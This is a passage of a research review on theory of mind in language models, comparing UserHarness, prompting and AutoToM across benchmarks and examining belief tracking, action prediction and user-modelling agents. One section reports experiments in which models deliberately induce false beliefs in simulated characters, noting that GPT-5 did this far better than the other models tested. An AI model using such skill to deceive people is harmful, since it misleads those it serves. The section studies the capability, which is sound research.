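Trackers such as HopTrace infer people's beliefs but don't represent their goals. Inverse planners such as AutoToM infer both from behaviour, but usually rely on a language model to guess what a person saw. UserHarness, which Qian and colleagues released in May 2026, puts observations, beliefs, goals and actions into one record, called a trace. They compared it with prompting and inverse planning on five benchmarks and report that it had the highest average accuracy.

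### How UserHarness reaches an answer

The observation and update functions given earlier, Ω and Γ, supply the first half of the trace. Two more functions complete the loop. Here G(u) is person u's goal, π picks an action from the goal and the belief, and T works out how that action changes the world:

A(u, t) = π(G(u), B(u, t))

E(t + 1) = T(E(t), A(u, t))

The state of the world is not an input to π, so people act on their mistaken beliefs. Suppose Ben comes back for the key in version A, and we ask whether he will look first in the box or the drawer.

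| Step | Done by | What happens in version A |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Language model | Lists the people, the key, its two locations and Ben's exit, and turns each answer option into a claim |
| Build the trace | Code | Ben last saw the key go into the drawer, so he still believes it is there and will open the drawer |
| Check the options | Code | Rejects "box", which requires Ben to know about a move he missed, and accepts "drawer" |
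| Audit | Language model | Assumes each option is true and looks for a contradiction with the trace |
| Fall back | Language model | Answers the question itself, under the same rules, but only if the code could not |

The audit prompt tells the model to accept the code's answer unless it finds a concrete contradiction in that answer and none in another option. The rule for nested beliefs is that people who watch an event together each assume the others saw it, until someone leaves. In version B, this rule gives the right answer about Ana's belief about Ben, provided the code does not count the window as part of the room.

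Each benchmark also has its own rules for filling in the trace. In MMToM-QA, someone who looks into a container and moves on is assumed not to have found what they want. In MuMA-ToM, a speaker is helping if they send a listener to the right place and hindering if they send them to the wrong one. Qian and colleagues describe these rules as interface specifications, but the MuMA-ToM rule does more than that, because it treats a misleading remark as an attempt to hinder. This works because the benchmark's questions rule out honest mistakes, which a real colleague might make.

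### The same rules as a prompt

Qian and colleagues compared UserHarness with three prompts, none of which gives the model a trace:

- The direct prompt asks the model to answer using only the story.
- The paradox prompt has the model assume each option is true in turn, look for contradictions with the story, and choose the option that has none.
- The ledger prompt gives the model rules much like those in UserHarness and has it work through the changes in order, all in free text.

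The ledger prompt is the most informative control, because it shares UserHarness's principles but leaves the model to apply them. Some of its rules are quite specific. One is that a person who sees an item become dry, safe or fixed goes ahead with their task.

The table gives accuracy (%) with GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight OpenAI model that did best with prompts alone. AutoToM's scores are for GPT-4o. The rules-only version of UserHarness uses no language model.

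| Benchmark | Questions | Direct | Ledger | AutoToM | Rules only | UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 12,000 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BigToM | 1,200 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 86.9 | 6.75 | 93.8 |
| MMToM-QA | 600 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 900 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 81.4 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| HiToM | 1,200 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Macro accuracy | | 78.42 | 79.65 | 82.43 | 75.63 | 94.74 |

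Macro accuracy is the plain average of the five scores, so MMToM-QA's 600 questions count as much as ToMi's 12,000. UserHarness's macro accuracy ranged from 92.29% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, to 95.94% with Claude Opus 4.7.

The twelve backbones therefore differed by only 3.65 points. Qian and colleagues report a difference of 26.75 points across eight backbones with direct prompts, taking GPT-5.4, at 72.61%, as the best direct solver. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 78.42% in their results, so the difference is 32.56 points.

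They take the narrow range as a sign that the scaffold helps weak and strong models alike. But nearly all of the remaining variation comes from BigToM. On the other four benchmarks, each of the 11 backbones with separate published scores averages between 94.7% and 95.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model does as well there as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the backbone is probably contributing little.

### What the rules achieve alone

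The rules-only version, which uses no language model, confirms this by averaging 92.9% on the four benchmarks other than BigToM. Adding Qwen3-32B raises the average to 95.2%, mostly through gains on MMToM-QA. The rules alone also score higher than AutoToM on all four benchmarks.

Qian and colleagues refined the rules by looking at the stories, questions and options in the test sets, but not at the correct answers. They therefore could not fit the rules to individual questions, but they could make sure that the code recognised every sentence pattern in the test. When a program has generated the stories, recognising those patterns is most of what the rules have to do. The scores therefore don't show how well the rules would handle a story with unfamiliar wording.

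Yi and colleagues propose using results of this kind to check what a benchmark measures. If a program that tracks the state of the world solves the benchmark, it may mainly test parsing and state tracking. Only errors that remain after correct tracking are good evidence of trouble reasoning about beliefs, and on ToMi no such errors remain. Qian and colleagues also warn that some benchmarks may overstate the theory of mind of the models that pass them.

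The perfect score on ToMi is also odd because some of the benchmark's official answers may be wrong. As mentioned earlier, You and colleagues computed their own answers to ToMi's second-order questions. Their answers matched only 68% of the official ones on questions that the benchmark classes as not requiring theory of mind, and all of them on the rest. If the official answers are wrong where the two differ, a correct solver cannot score 100% on these questions, so the 12,000 questions used for UserHarness probably include few second-order ones or come from a corrected version of ToMi.

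The MuMA-ToM result also needs explaining. Shi and colleagues designed the benchmark so that text alone would not be enough. When the two people don't talk, for example, half of the interaction is in the text and the other half is in the video. Qian and colleagues say that UserHarness used only text, so it had strictly less information than AutoToM on some benchmarks. Yet the rules score 93.7% on MuMA-ToM, about the same as people who had both text and video (93.5%).

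The text given to UserHarness may include a written account of the video, in which case it did not have less information. Otherwise, the wording of the questions and options must reveal many of the answers. The first explanation seems more likely, since GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.8% on the same text with a direct prompt.

### BigToM, where the rules fail

BigToM is the only one of the five benchmarks whose stories don't follow a fixed pattern of wording. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) wrote a causal template with slots for a person's goal, what they perceive, what they believe, an event that changes the situation, and what they do next. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, and a program combined the resulting sentences into 25 versions of each story.

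In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A co-worker swaps it for almond milk. The versions support three main kinds of question:

- **Forward belief:** the story specifies whether Noor saw the swap, and the question is which milk she believes is in the pitcher.
- **Forward action:** the story again specifies what she saw, and the question is what she will do.
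- **Backward belief:** the story gives only her next action, and the question is what she believes.

If Noor makes the drink with the milk in the pitcher, she probably believes it is oat milk. Inferring her belief from her action in this way is inverse planning. But the story doesn't rule out that she noticed the swap and carried on. People got only 82% of backward questions right when the character knew about the change and 72% when the character did not. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about what the character had learned.

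Zhang and colleagues, who built AutoToM, tested several methods on these backward questions. The table gives each method's accuracy (%) alongside human results from Gandhi and colleagues.

| Solver | Person knows about the change | Person does not know |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o, direct question | 63.5 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o with SimToM | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o with AutoToM | 73.0 | 78.5 |
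| DeepSeek-R1, direct question | 74.5 | 82.5 |

SimToM's two scores add up to 100. Since each question has only two options, this means SimToM attributed the outdated belief in 75% of cases whether or not the action fitted that belief. It first filters the story by what the person knows, but here the only clue to what the person knows is their action. AutoToM uses the action and scores much higher. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model without a scaffold, scores slightly higher still.

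The rules-only version of UserHarness scores 6.75% on BigToM, where guessing between two options would score about 50%. Qian and colleagues conclude that models are crucial in more complex settings, but difficulty alone cannot explain a score so far below chance. Reversing every answer would give 93.25%, so the program's answers carry a lot of information about the correct ones. When the rules can't decide, the program is supposed to choose a default option. The likely cause of the low score is a fault in that default or in how the program matched its conclusions to the options.

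If the program had guessed on BigToM, its rules-only macro accuracy would have been about 84.3% without using a model, higher than AutoToM's 82.43%.

The ledger prompt beats UserHarness on BigToM with all eight backbones tested on both. The difference is 0.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 9.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 92.2% with the ledger and 82.8% with UserHarness. So on the benchmark with the most varied prose, writing the rules in a prompt works better than running them through the full system. This result may not carry over to other prose, because the ledger's rules about items becoming dry or fixed closely fit BigToM's stories.

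Even BigToM barely tests the full loop, in which actions go on to change beliefs. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a single-step benchmark with only a few, mutually exclusive beliefs. Noor misses one change and takes one action, and the story ends before that action can alter what she or anyone else believes.

### When models overrule the trace

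In a further experiment, Qian and colleagues let each model replace the code's answer whenever it rejected the reasoning in its audit. Macro accuracy fell with every backbone they tested. Many of the answers the models rejected were correct, and they missed most of the wrong ones. Stronger models were not reliably better at this.

The conclusion that models should not be free to override these answers is sound, but the finding partly reflects how often the code is right. If the code gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and an auditor rejects 10% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, the auditor will reject 95 right answers and 35 wrong ones. So 73% of its rejections are mistakes, even though it is seven times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. On unfamiliar stories, where the code would make more errors, the same auditor might improve the results.

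Some of the answers marked wrong may also be correct. With Qwen3-32B, UserHarness made about 260 errors across the five benchmarks, and HiToM's conflicting labels probably account for about half of them. An auditor could not find those errors by checking the story.

### Unequal terms

AutoToM's scores, along with those of SimToM and the other earlier methods, come from Zhang and colleagues' paper. (The two AutoToM scores on MMToM-QA mentioned earlier come from different versions of that paper, and Qian and colleagues use the higher one.) All of these methods ran on GPT-4o, so they can be compared with each other:

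| Method, all with GPT-4o | Macro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoToM | 82.43 |
| SimToM | 65.41 |
| Direct question | 63.39 |
| LIMP | 48.94 |
| BIP-ALM | 42.10 |

AutoToM's 19-point lead over asking the same model directly is therefore a fair measure of what inverse planning added, although AutoToM also used far more computation. LIMP and BIP-ALM score poorly (LIMP gets 6.5% on HiToM), largely because they were built for household searches.

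The comparison between AutoToM and UserHarness is much less fair, because of the older backbone and because the test sets differ. Counting questions about where someone will search, 80% of AutoToM's 1,000 ToMi questions are about beliefs, compared with only half of UserHarness's 12,000. The rest are about where an object is or was, and GPT-4o always got those right. Reweighting AutoToM's scores to match UserHarness's mix of questions would raise its ToMi result from 88% to about 91%. On HiToM, AutoToM had the easier task, since Zhang and colleagues used only the shortest stories.

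A stronger backbone would probably help AutoToM, but the larger difference is that AutoToM applies one general procedure to every benchmark, while UserHarness has separate rules for each. Qian and colleagues note that UserHarness beats AutoToM even with Qwen3-8B, a small model. Since the rules alone beat AutoToM on four benchmarks without a model, the Qwen3-8B result mostly shows the value of specialised code. Inverse planning can also come close to UserHarness when it has a good record of events. PIP-ToM, described earlier, scored 92.6% on MuMA-ToM with GPT-4o.

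#### Unreadable answers

For the prompt baselines, a program reads the model's final line and counts any answer in the wrong format as an error. Some scores are so low that formatting errors are the only likely explanation. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 6.2% on ToMi (744 of 12,000 questions), while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 54.5%. The 6,000 ToMi questions about where an object is or was are easy, and every model that Zhang and colleagues prompted directly answered all its questions of this kind correctly. On HiToM, Qwen3-8B scored zero with the paradox prompt, while choosing at random among 15 containers would have given about 80 correct answers out of 1,200.

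These failures inflate the largest gains. UserHarness improved Qwen3-14B's macro accuracy by 49 points over direct prompting, but the gain would have been about 39 points if that model had matched Qwen3-8B on ToMi. Stronger backbones show fewer signs of these failures. With GPT-OSS-120B, UserHarness beats the best prompt by 15 points.

#### Compute

Qian and colleagues report that UserHarness needs only 156 to 187 tokens per question, fewer than many of the prompt-only runs, but they count different things for different methods. The prompt-only figures include everything the model reads and writes, while the UserHarness figures cover translation, proof and a few other steps, with no mention of the audit. The UserHarness figures probably also leave out most of the text the model reads, since it has to read every story to translate it. UserHarness may well use fewer tokens, but we can't tell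 from these figures how many fewer.

### What survives

With the same backbone, UserHarness clearly beats prompting on four of the five benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B, its lead over the best of the three prompts ranges from 12 points on HiToM to 28 on MMToM-QA. Unreadable answers are unlikely to explain gaps that large in a model that otherwise answers well. Once code has the right events, the fact that a character has left stays recorded as the story continues.

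This is useful when the format is known in advance. An assistant built into a messaging system can see from the log who received each message. Rules written for that log would apply to every conversation in it, so a small model might be enough.

The results don't show that the full system is better than simpler combinations. Using the rules alone on four benchmarks and the ledger prompt on BigToM would give Llama 3.1 8B a macro accuracy of 92.7%, slightly above the 92.3% it reached with UserHarness. With GPT-5.4, the same combination would reach 93.9%, compared with 95.6% for UserHarness.

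They also do not show that checking options against a trace is better than inverse planning in general. UserHarness looks for the option that fits the trace, whereas AutoToM gives each possibility a probability. Zhang and colleagues compared those probabilities with people's judgements about someone walking towards food trucks that were not all in view. Across seven scenarios, AutoToM's correlation with people's judgements was 0.88 for what the walker wanted and 0.73 for what the walker believed, compared with 0.30 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. When behaviour fits several explanations, an assistant needs probabilities like these to decide whether to act or ask for clarification.

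### A comparison that would settle the rest

To separate the effects of the record, the code and the extra computation, researchers could run the following versions on the same backbone:

| Version | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Direct question with extended thinking | What the model can do unaided |
| Repeated direct questions with a majority vote | The effect of more computation |
| Ledger and answer in one call | The effect of writing a record |
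| Ledger in one call, answer from the ledger alone in another | The effect of removing the story |
| UserHarness with its rules frozen | The effect of updating the record with code |
| AutoToM | The effect of weighing explanations of behaviour |
| Answer from a correct record written by people | Errors of reasoning, as opposed to errors in the record |

They should repeat this with a small model and a current reasoning model, since the benefit of a scaffold may shrink as models improve. Every version should have the same limit on total tokens, including prompts and audits. AutoToM needs about 10,000 tokens per question, so testing limits of 2,000, 10,000 and 30,000 would show whether a method is better or only uses more tokens. They should allow one retry for an unreadable answer and separately report any answers that are still unreadable.

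The stories matter most. People who have never seen the rules should write them after the code is frozen, in formats that none of the five benchmarks uses, such as email threads, calendar changes and meeting transcripts. Some should state who saw what, and others should only imply it through behaviour. Each story needs a second version in which the character does learn of the change, so that a system can't score well by always assuming the character doesn't know. Half the questions should have no answer options, because UserHarness works by eliminating options. People other than the writers should check the answers against the text.

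With 1,000 stories and one question on each, a five-point difference in accuracy would be clear. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points.

If UserHarness still beats the two-call ledger on these stories, updating beliefs in code helps beyond the formats its rules were written for. If it leads only on the old benchmarks, that lead came from fitting the rules to the benchmarks' wording. If repeated direct questions do as well as the ledger, extra computation explains the ledger's advantage. AutoToM should compare best with the other methods on the stories where behaviour is the only evidence. If it doesn't, even with a current backbone, a trace may be enough for those stories too.

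## From knowing a belief to predicting or choosing an action

An assistant that has correctly recorded Ben's belief still has to predict that he will open the drawer, and perhaps decide that it should call him before he does. Language models often fail to predict or choose the action even when they identify the belief correctly.

### Three questions about one story

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured the two steps separately. Their benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone is unaware of an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three two-option questions:

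- **Mental state:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question tests explicit theory of mind, which is naming a mental state. The other two test applied theory of mind, which is using that state to predict or judge behaviour. The explicit-to-applied gap is the difference in accuracy:

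gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so a model has to know that shoppers can't look inside a Pringles can. These are the scores (%) of some of the 21 models tested:

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
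| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing because it usually called the purchase unreasonable. It judged Mary as if she had its information about the mould. This is perspective leakage again, but here it occurs after the model has correctly answered that Mary is unaware of the mould.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from predicting actions based on facts the character doesn't know. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned from the snake's presence that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. The reasoning didn't include how the neighbour could know about the snake.

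Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, so most people presumably don't take "reasonable" to mean sensible in light of all the facts. On that reading, buying mouldy chips would not be reasonable.

A bigger problem is that every character in SimpleToM is unaware, so the correct answers are always that the person doesn't know, will carry on as normal and acted reasonably. A program that always assumed ignorance could score 100% on all three questions. Some of the near-perfect mental-state scores may therefore reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance, like the one o3-mini showed on the reworded version of ToMi. Matched stories in which Mary has seen the mould would reveal such a bias.

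GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in these results. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested two later models on 891 SimpleToM questions but reported only a combined score for the three question types. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 67.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.7%. If the three types were equally common and GPT-5.6 Luna got nearly every mental-state question right, it answered about a quarter of the applied questions correctly. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, and extended thinking might raise both scores.

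### Reminders, worked answers and test-time training

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, from October 2026, examines whether small models can close the gap with help. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B named the mental state correctly in 99.4% of cases but predicted behaviour correctly in only 28.9% and scored 26.2% on judgement. The gap between its mental-state score and its pooled score on behaviour and judgement was 71.9 points. Its overall accuracy of 51.5% looks like guessing, but it averages one high score and two low ones.

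The researchers compared three kinds of help:

- **Mental-state reminder:** The model first answers the mental-state question. The prompt for the behaviour or judgement question then includes that question and the model's own answer.
- **Worked answer:** The prompt includes a solved behaviour question from the same family of stories.
- **Belief-state test-time training:** The model trains briefly on the solved question instead of reading it in the prompt. The researchers attach a small set of adjustable weights to the top quarter of its layers, take three training steps, ask the new question and then reset the weights.

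Each training step makes the correct option more likely relative to the others. If *s* is the log-likelihood that the model gives an option, the loss for one solved question is

loss = −log [exp(s of the correct option) / Σ exp(s of each option)]

The table shows the results (%) for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Help given | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
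| Instruction to think step by step | 100.0 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| Test-time training | 99.2 | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Reminder and test-time training | 99.8 | 69.7 | 33.7 |
| Worked answer | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 |

The reminder alone accounts for 34 of the 41 points that the best combination adds to behaviour prediction. The worked answer did slightly better than the reminder on behaviour but nearly halved the judgement score. Judgement also fell for Qwen2.5-7B, from 74.0% to 45.4%. A worked answer gives the right option but not the reason for it, and in SimpleToM the person always carries on as normal in the correct behaviour answer. A model could copy that pattern without taking into account what the person knows, which would help with behaviour questions but not with judgement.

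The size of the gap depends on the scoring. This study took the option text with the highest total log-likelihood as the model's answer. Gu and colleagues measured 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on the same three question types, a gap of about 42 points instead of 72. Log-likelihood scoring is especially unsuitable for the third model, GPT-oss-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before it answers, so its 3.1% on judgement probably understates its ability.

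The study also tested its two-prompt version of SymbolicToM on HiToM's nested questions. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.5% for Llama and from 40.7% to 43.0% for Qwen, but fell from 32.6% to 25.7% for GPT-oss-20B. Showing up to four worked answers about the same story helped much more, raising accuracy to about 60% for Llama and Qwen.

Those worked answers may have revealed the correct answer, since most of HiToM's fourth-order questions have the same answer as a simpler question about the same story. Much of the gain disappeared when the worked answers came from other stories, with Llama scoring 42.5% and Qwen 48.2%.

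### Missing ability or unused ability?

A model that fails to predict Mary's behaviour may be unable to infer her action from her belief, or it may be able to but not use her belief when making the prediction. The first problem calls for a better model and the second for a better prompt.

Larger models' responses to reminders favour the second explanation. A reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o still got only 42.2% of judgements right with the reminder, but *Applying theory of mind*, from Ai2, which also developed SimpleToM, reports 94.7% when a chain-of-thought prompt was added. GPT-4o could evidently make the inference when given enough hints.

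But the hints remove part of the task. Applying theory of mind includes noticing that Mary's awareness matters, and an assistant's user won't point that out. A reminder also both raises the question of whether she is aware and answers it, and either could be the reason it helps.

Chung and colleagues separated them using Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that picks from a list of options and gives each a probability. They tested it on 200 behaviour questions from SimpleToM:

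| Added to the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0 |
| The mental-state question, without an answer | 80.5 |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5 |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5 |
| The question and a fixed "No" | 88.5 |

The question alone produced two-thirds of the gain. Even when the question was followed by the opposite of Jev's answer, which was presumably wrong most of the time, accuracy was higher than without the question. The fixed "No" did as well as Jev's own answer because nobody in SimpleToM is aware of the hidden fact. Much of a reminder's benefit on this benchmark comes from directing attention to what the person knows, and these results don't show that working out the belief for each story adds anything. But three of the four smaller models of the same type did worse with the question and their own answer than with nothing added.

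Other results look more like missing ability. DynToM, a benchmark that *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* also used, follows two characters through five scenes. In one trial, a hotel analyst suspects some guests, learns they are on a scavenger hunt, and later catches an employee falsifying the inventory. The model has to choose the option that describes how his belief changed. The researchers gave the models a correct table of the character's belief, emotion, intention and action in each scene. Overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. Guessing would give about 14%. The table already held the successive beliefs, so these models had trouble comparing entries even in a correct record.

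*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations from counselling, emotional support and fundraising. A model receives only a profile of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, and picks the continuation that fits from four options. Most of the 14 models scored at least 80% when inferring such states from a conversation, but when predicting the continuation from a profile, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83% on prediction. Adding its reasoning to weaker models' prompts raised their scores by up to 76 points, although the reasoning may simply have led them to Gemini's answer.

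Predicting the continuation may be harder than the gap in ability suggests. The human checkers disagreed so often about the correct continuation that Yadav and colleagues kept only 54% of the prediction questions. A professional counsellor then correctly answered all 20 questions in a sample of those retained, so a person can work out the answers to at least those. The models' accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers restored more of the conversation. A profile is therefore a poor substitute for the conversation it came from, and whatever chooses an assistant's actions should receive both.

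The two explanations can hold for different models and tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly had the ability but didn't use it on two-sentence stories. Models with 7 to 20 billion parameters got most answers wrong when following a belief through five scenes, even with a correct record.

### Changing what someone believes

Predicting behaviour requires a single inference, whereas changing someone's belief requires planning ahead. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Moore and colleagues tested this with a chat task in which a player had to learn another party's beliefs and desires and present facts that would change that party's choice. People did better than o1-preview on this task.

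In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) removed the chat, so the model can act only by sending characters in and out of rooms, moving objects or changing an object's state. The characters obey, and they learn from whatever happens in their room. Suppose the goal is for Ben to believe the key is in the drawer when it is in the box. The model can put the key in the drawer in front of Ben, send him out, and then move the key to the box.

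Each of the 600 tasks combines up to three goals, of up to second order, in a setting such as a hospital or a hotel. Each task also has a question version, which consists of a finished story in which the characters hold the intended beliefs, followed by questions about those beliefs. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives pass rates, as percentages, on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from the published counts.

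| Model | Question version | Action version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

All four models were about equally good at reading beliefs from a story, but GPT-5 was far better than the other three at producing beliefs. It also achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks where it had failed the question version. This may be because an acting model can choose a simple route to the goal, while the question version may present a more complicated one.

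GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of all tasks and was the only model to outperform people. The human results come from 40 online participants who had passed two simple versions of the task and used a click-and-drag display instead of text. On tasks with false beliefs, their average was between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and was not significantly different from Sonnet 4.5's.

Slater and colleagues also conclude that GPT-5 was less robust than people across settings. The variances they report mean that GPT-5's pass rate typically differed from its average by 4.7 percentage points, and people's by only 1 point. But each setting had just 120 tasks. If every attempt were independent, chance alone would produce a spread of about 3.7 points at an 80% pass rate and 4.6 points at 50%. GPT-5 varied only slightly more than that, and people varied much less, so the difference may be mostly due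 to chance.

All the models, like the human participants, were better at inducing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, since it suggests that models are better at informing than at deceiving. The likely reason is that a model can give Ben a true belief just by letting him see the key, but to give him a false one it must also control what he misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of inducing a false belief were about a sixth of its odds of inducing a true one. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5, so this safeguard seems to weaken as models become better planners.

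### Acting with partners who know different things

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed several agents in a simulated house, each with private information, limited access to rooms and few messages to send. They scored whether the agents completed each task, then asked the agents what their partners knew. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so failures should come from trouble handling information rather than trouble moving around the house.

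On the hard set, none of the seven models completed any single task in all three attempts. This is partly because 90% of the examples given to the task generator were tasks that a group of current models, including two of the seven tested (GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2), had failed. Gemini Pro correctly answered 63.3% of the hard set's questions about partners' knowledge but completed only 6.7% of attempts. On the standard set, its completion rate (39.2%) was higher than its accuracy on the questions (27.5%), while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures. The spacing of the percentages implies about 40 tasks in each set, so small differences mean little.

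Newer models aren't always better in interactive tests either. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* reports that leading reasoning models did significantly worse than older models on its theory-of-mind tasks, which are based on a word game.

### What a tracker has to pass on

For planning, a list of current beliefs is too little. An agent deciding whether to move the key now or after Ben leaves needs to know what he would believe in each case. It therefore needs access to the tracker's rules for observing and updating, so that it can apply them to events that haven't happened yet. (UserHarness's action step answers a different question, namely what Ben himself will do given his goal and belief.)

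The agent also needs to know which gaps in someone's knowledge matter and what it can do about them. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures in *EnactToM* and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. Several could have been avoided if the record had supplied the right detail at the right time:

| What the acting part needs | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Which fact a partner needs for their next step, and by when | An agent identified the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one |
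| Who still has to learn of a change | An agent opened a fridge but never told the partners whose task depended on knowing |
| Whom it can reach, and how many messages are left | An agent first wrote to someone it couldn't reach, then sent the reachable partner an irrelevant fact |
| What a partner is able to do | An agent repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter |

For an assistant helping Ben, "Ben believes the key is in the drawer" is less useful than "Ben wants the key, is on his way to the drawer, doesn't know the key was moved, and has his phone with him". From the second entry, the assistant can work out that it should message Ben's phone about the move before he reaches the drawer.

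Models may also need help with the decision itself. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed a check on the agents' private information, some of that information included guidance on how to coordinate, and the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. A tracker that adds an instruction such as "tell Ben now" may therefore help more than one that leaves the agent to work out what to do.

Changing an entry and seeing whether the action changes is a direct test of whether the agent uses its record. *EpiAgent* played worse with random guesses about its opponent, which suggests that it does use its record. Jev's predictions barely depended on the belief it was given. On Chung and colleagues' 200 BigToM questions, its accuracy was 97.5% when the prompt included its own answer about what the character believed and 97.0% when the prompt included the opposite answer.

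## Agents that keep a model of their user or partner

An assistant usually knows the person it is helping only through a short instruction, and perhaps a record of earlier conversations, and has to infer the rest. If an explicit model of that person is useful, it should improve the assistant's work as well as its answers to questions about beliefs. The largest reported improvement in an assistant's work is in programming.

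### A coding agent that consults a model of its user

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, paired a coding agent with a separate agent that only models the user. The coding agent can send it a question and the current session at any point. The user-modelling agent looks through its memory, in up to three steps, and returns suggestions with a confidence score. After each session it updates the memory, which has three levels:

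| Level | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sessions | The full history of each session | The user's request for help with migrating data |
| Session models | What the user wanted and preferred in one session | Wants to move to a new database in small, validated steps |
| Overall profile | Patterns across sessions | Backend developer, likes concise replies, wants tests written first |

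The user-modelling agent always has the profile in its context and searches the other two levels when needed. The coding agent receives only the suggestions, so a long history doesn't distract it from the code.

This memory holds preferences and intentions more than beliefs about the world. For Ben, it would record that he likes short messages, but it has no obvious place for his belief that the key is in the drawer. It doesn't track what he has seen, so the agent can't tell from it that he missed a change.

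To test the system, Zhou and colleagues built Stateful SWE-bench from 500 real software issues, each with unit tests that check the solution. They paired the issues with 15 developer profiles based on 453 real coding sessions. GPT-5 plays the developer. It receives the full issue but gives the agent only a vague instruction, then answers questions according to its profile. Under one profile, it answers only the first of several questions and ignores any asked after work has started. The agent can learn such habits from 20 earlier sessions with the same profile.

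With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the pair of agents solved 59.7% of the tasks and the coding agent alone solved 18.1%. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) But when the coding agent worked alone, it had no access to the earlier sessions, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the user model from the effect of having those sessions.

A fairer comparison is with a coding agent that can search the same history. Adding this search to Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its solve rate from 18.7% to 14.4%, so access to the history was not enough for that model. For Claude Sonnet 4, Zhou and colleagues show the history-searching agent's solve rate only in a chart, but they report that the simulated developers' average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 2.57 with the coding agent alone, 3.09 with history search and 3.62 with the user model. Access to the history therefore accounts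 for about half of the gain in satisfaction.

A smaller test, on samples of 100 tasks, also suggests a narrower gap in solve rates. A single-agent baseline solved 27.17% of tasks, and the pair solved 38.0% when the much smaller GPT-5 nano did the user modelling.

### Where the gain comes from

The unit tests don't check most of what the profiles contain, such as how to name a branch. A profile can therefore raise the solve rate mainly by helping the agent get information out of the simulated developer. Results on an older benchmark, Ambiguous SWE-bench, support this explanation. It uses similarly vague instructions, but its simulated user has no individual profile and there are no earlier sessions. These are the percentages solved with Claude Sonnet 4:

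| Benchmark | Coding agent alone | With user-modelling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous SWE-bench | 51.9 | 63.4 |
| Stateful SWE-bench | 18.1 | 59.7 |

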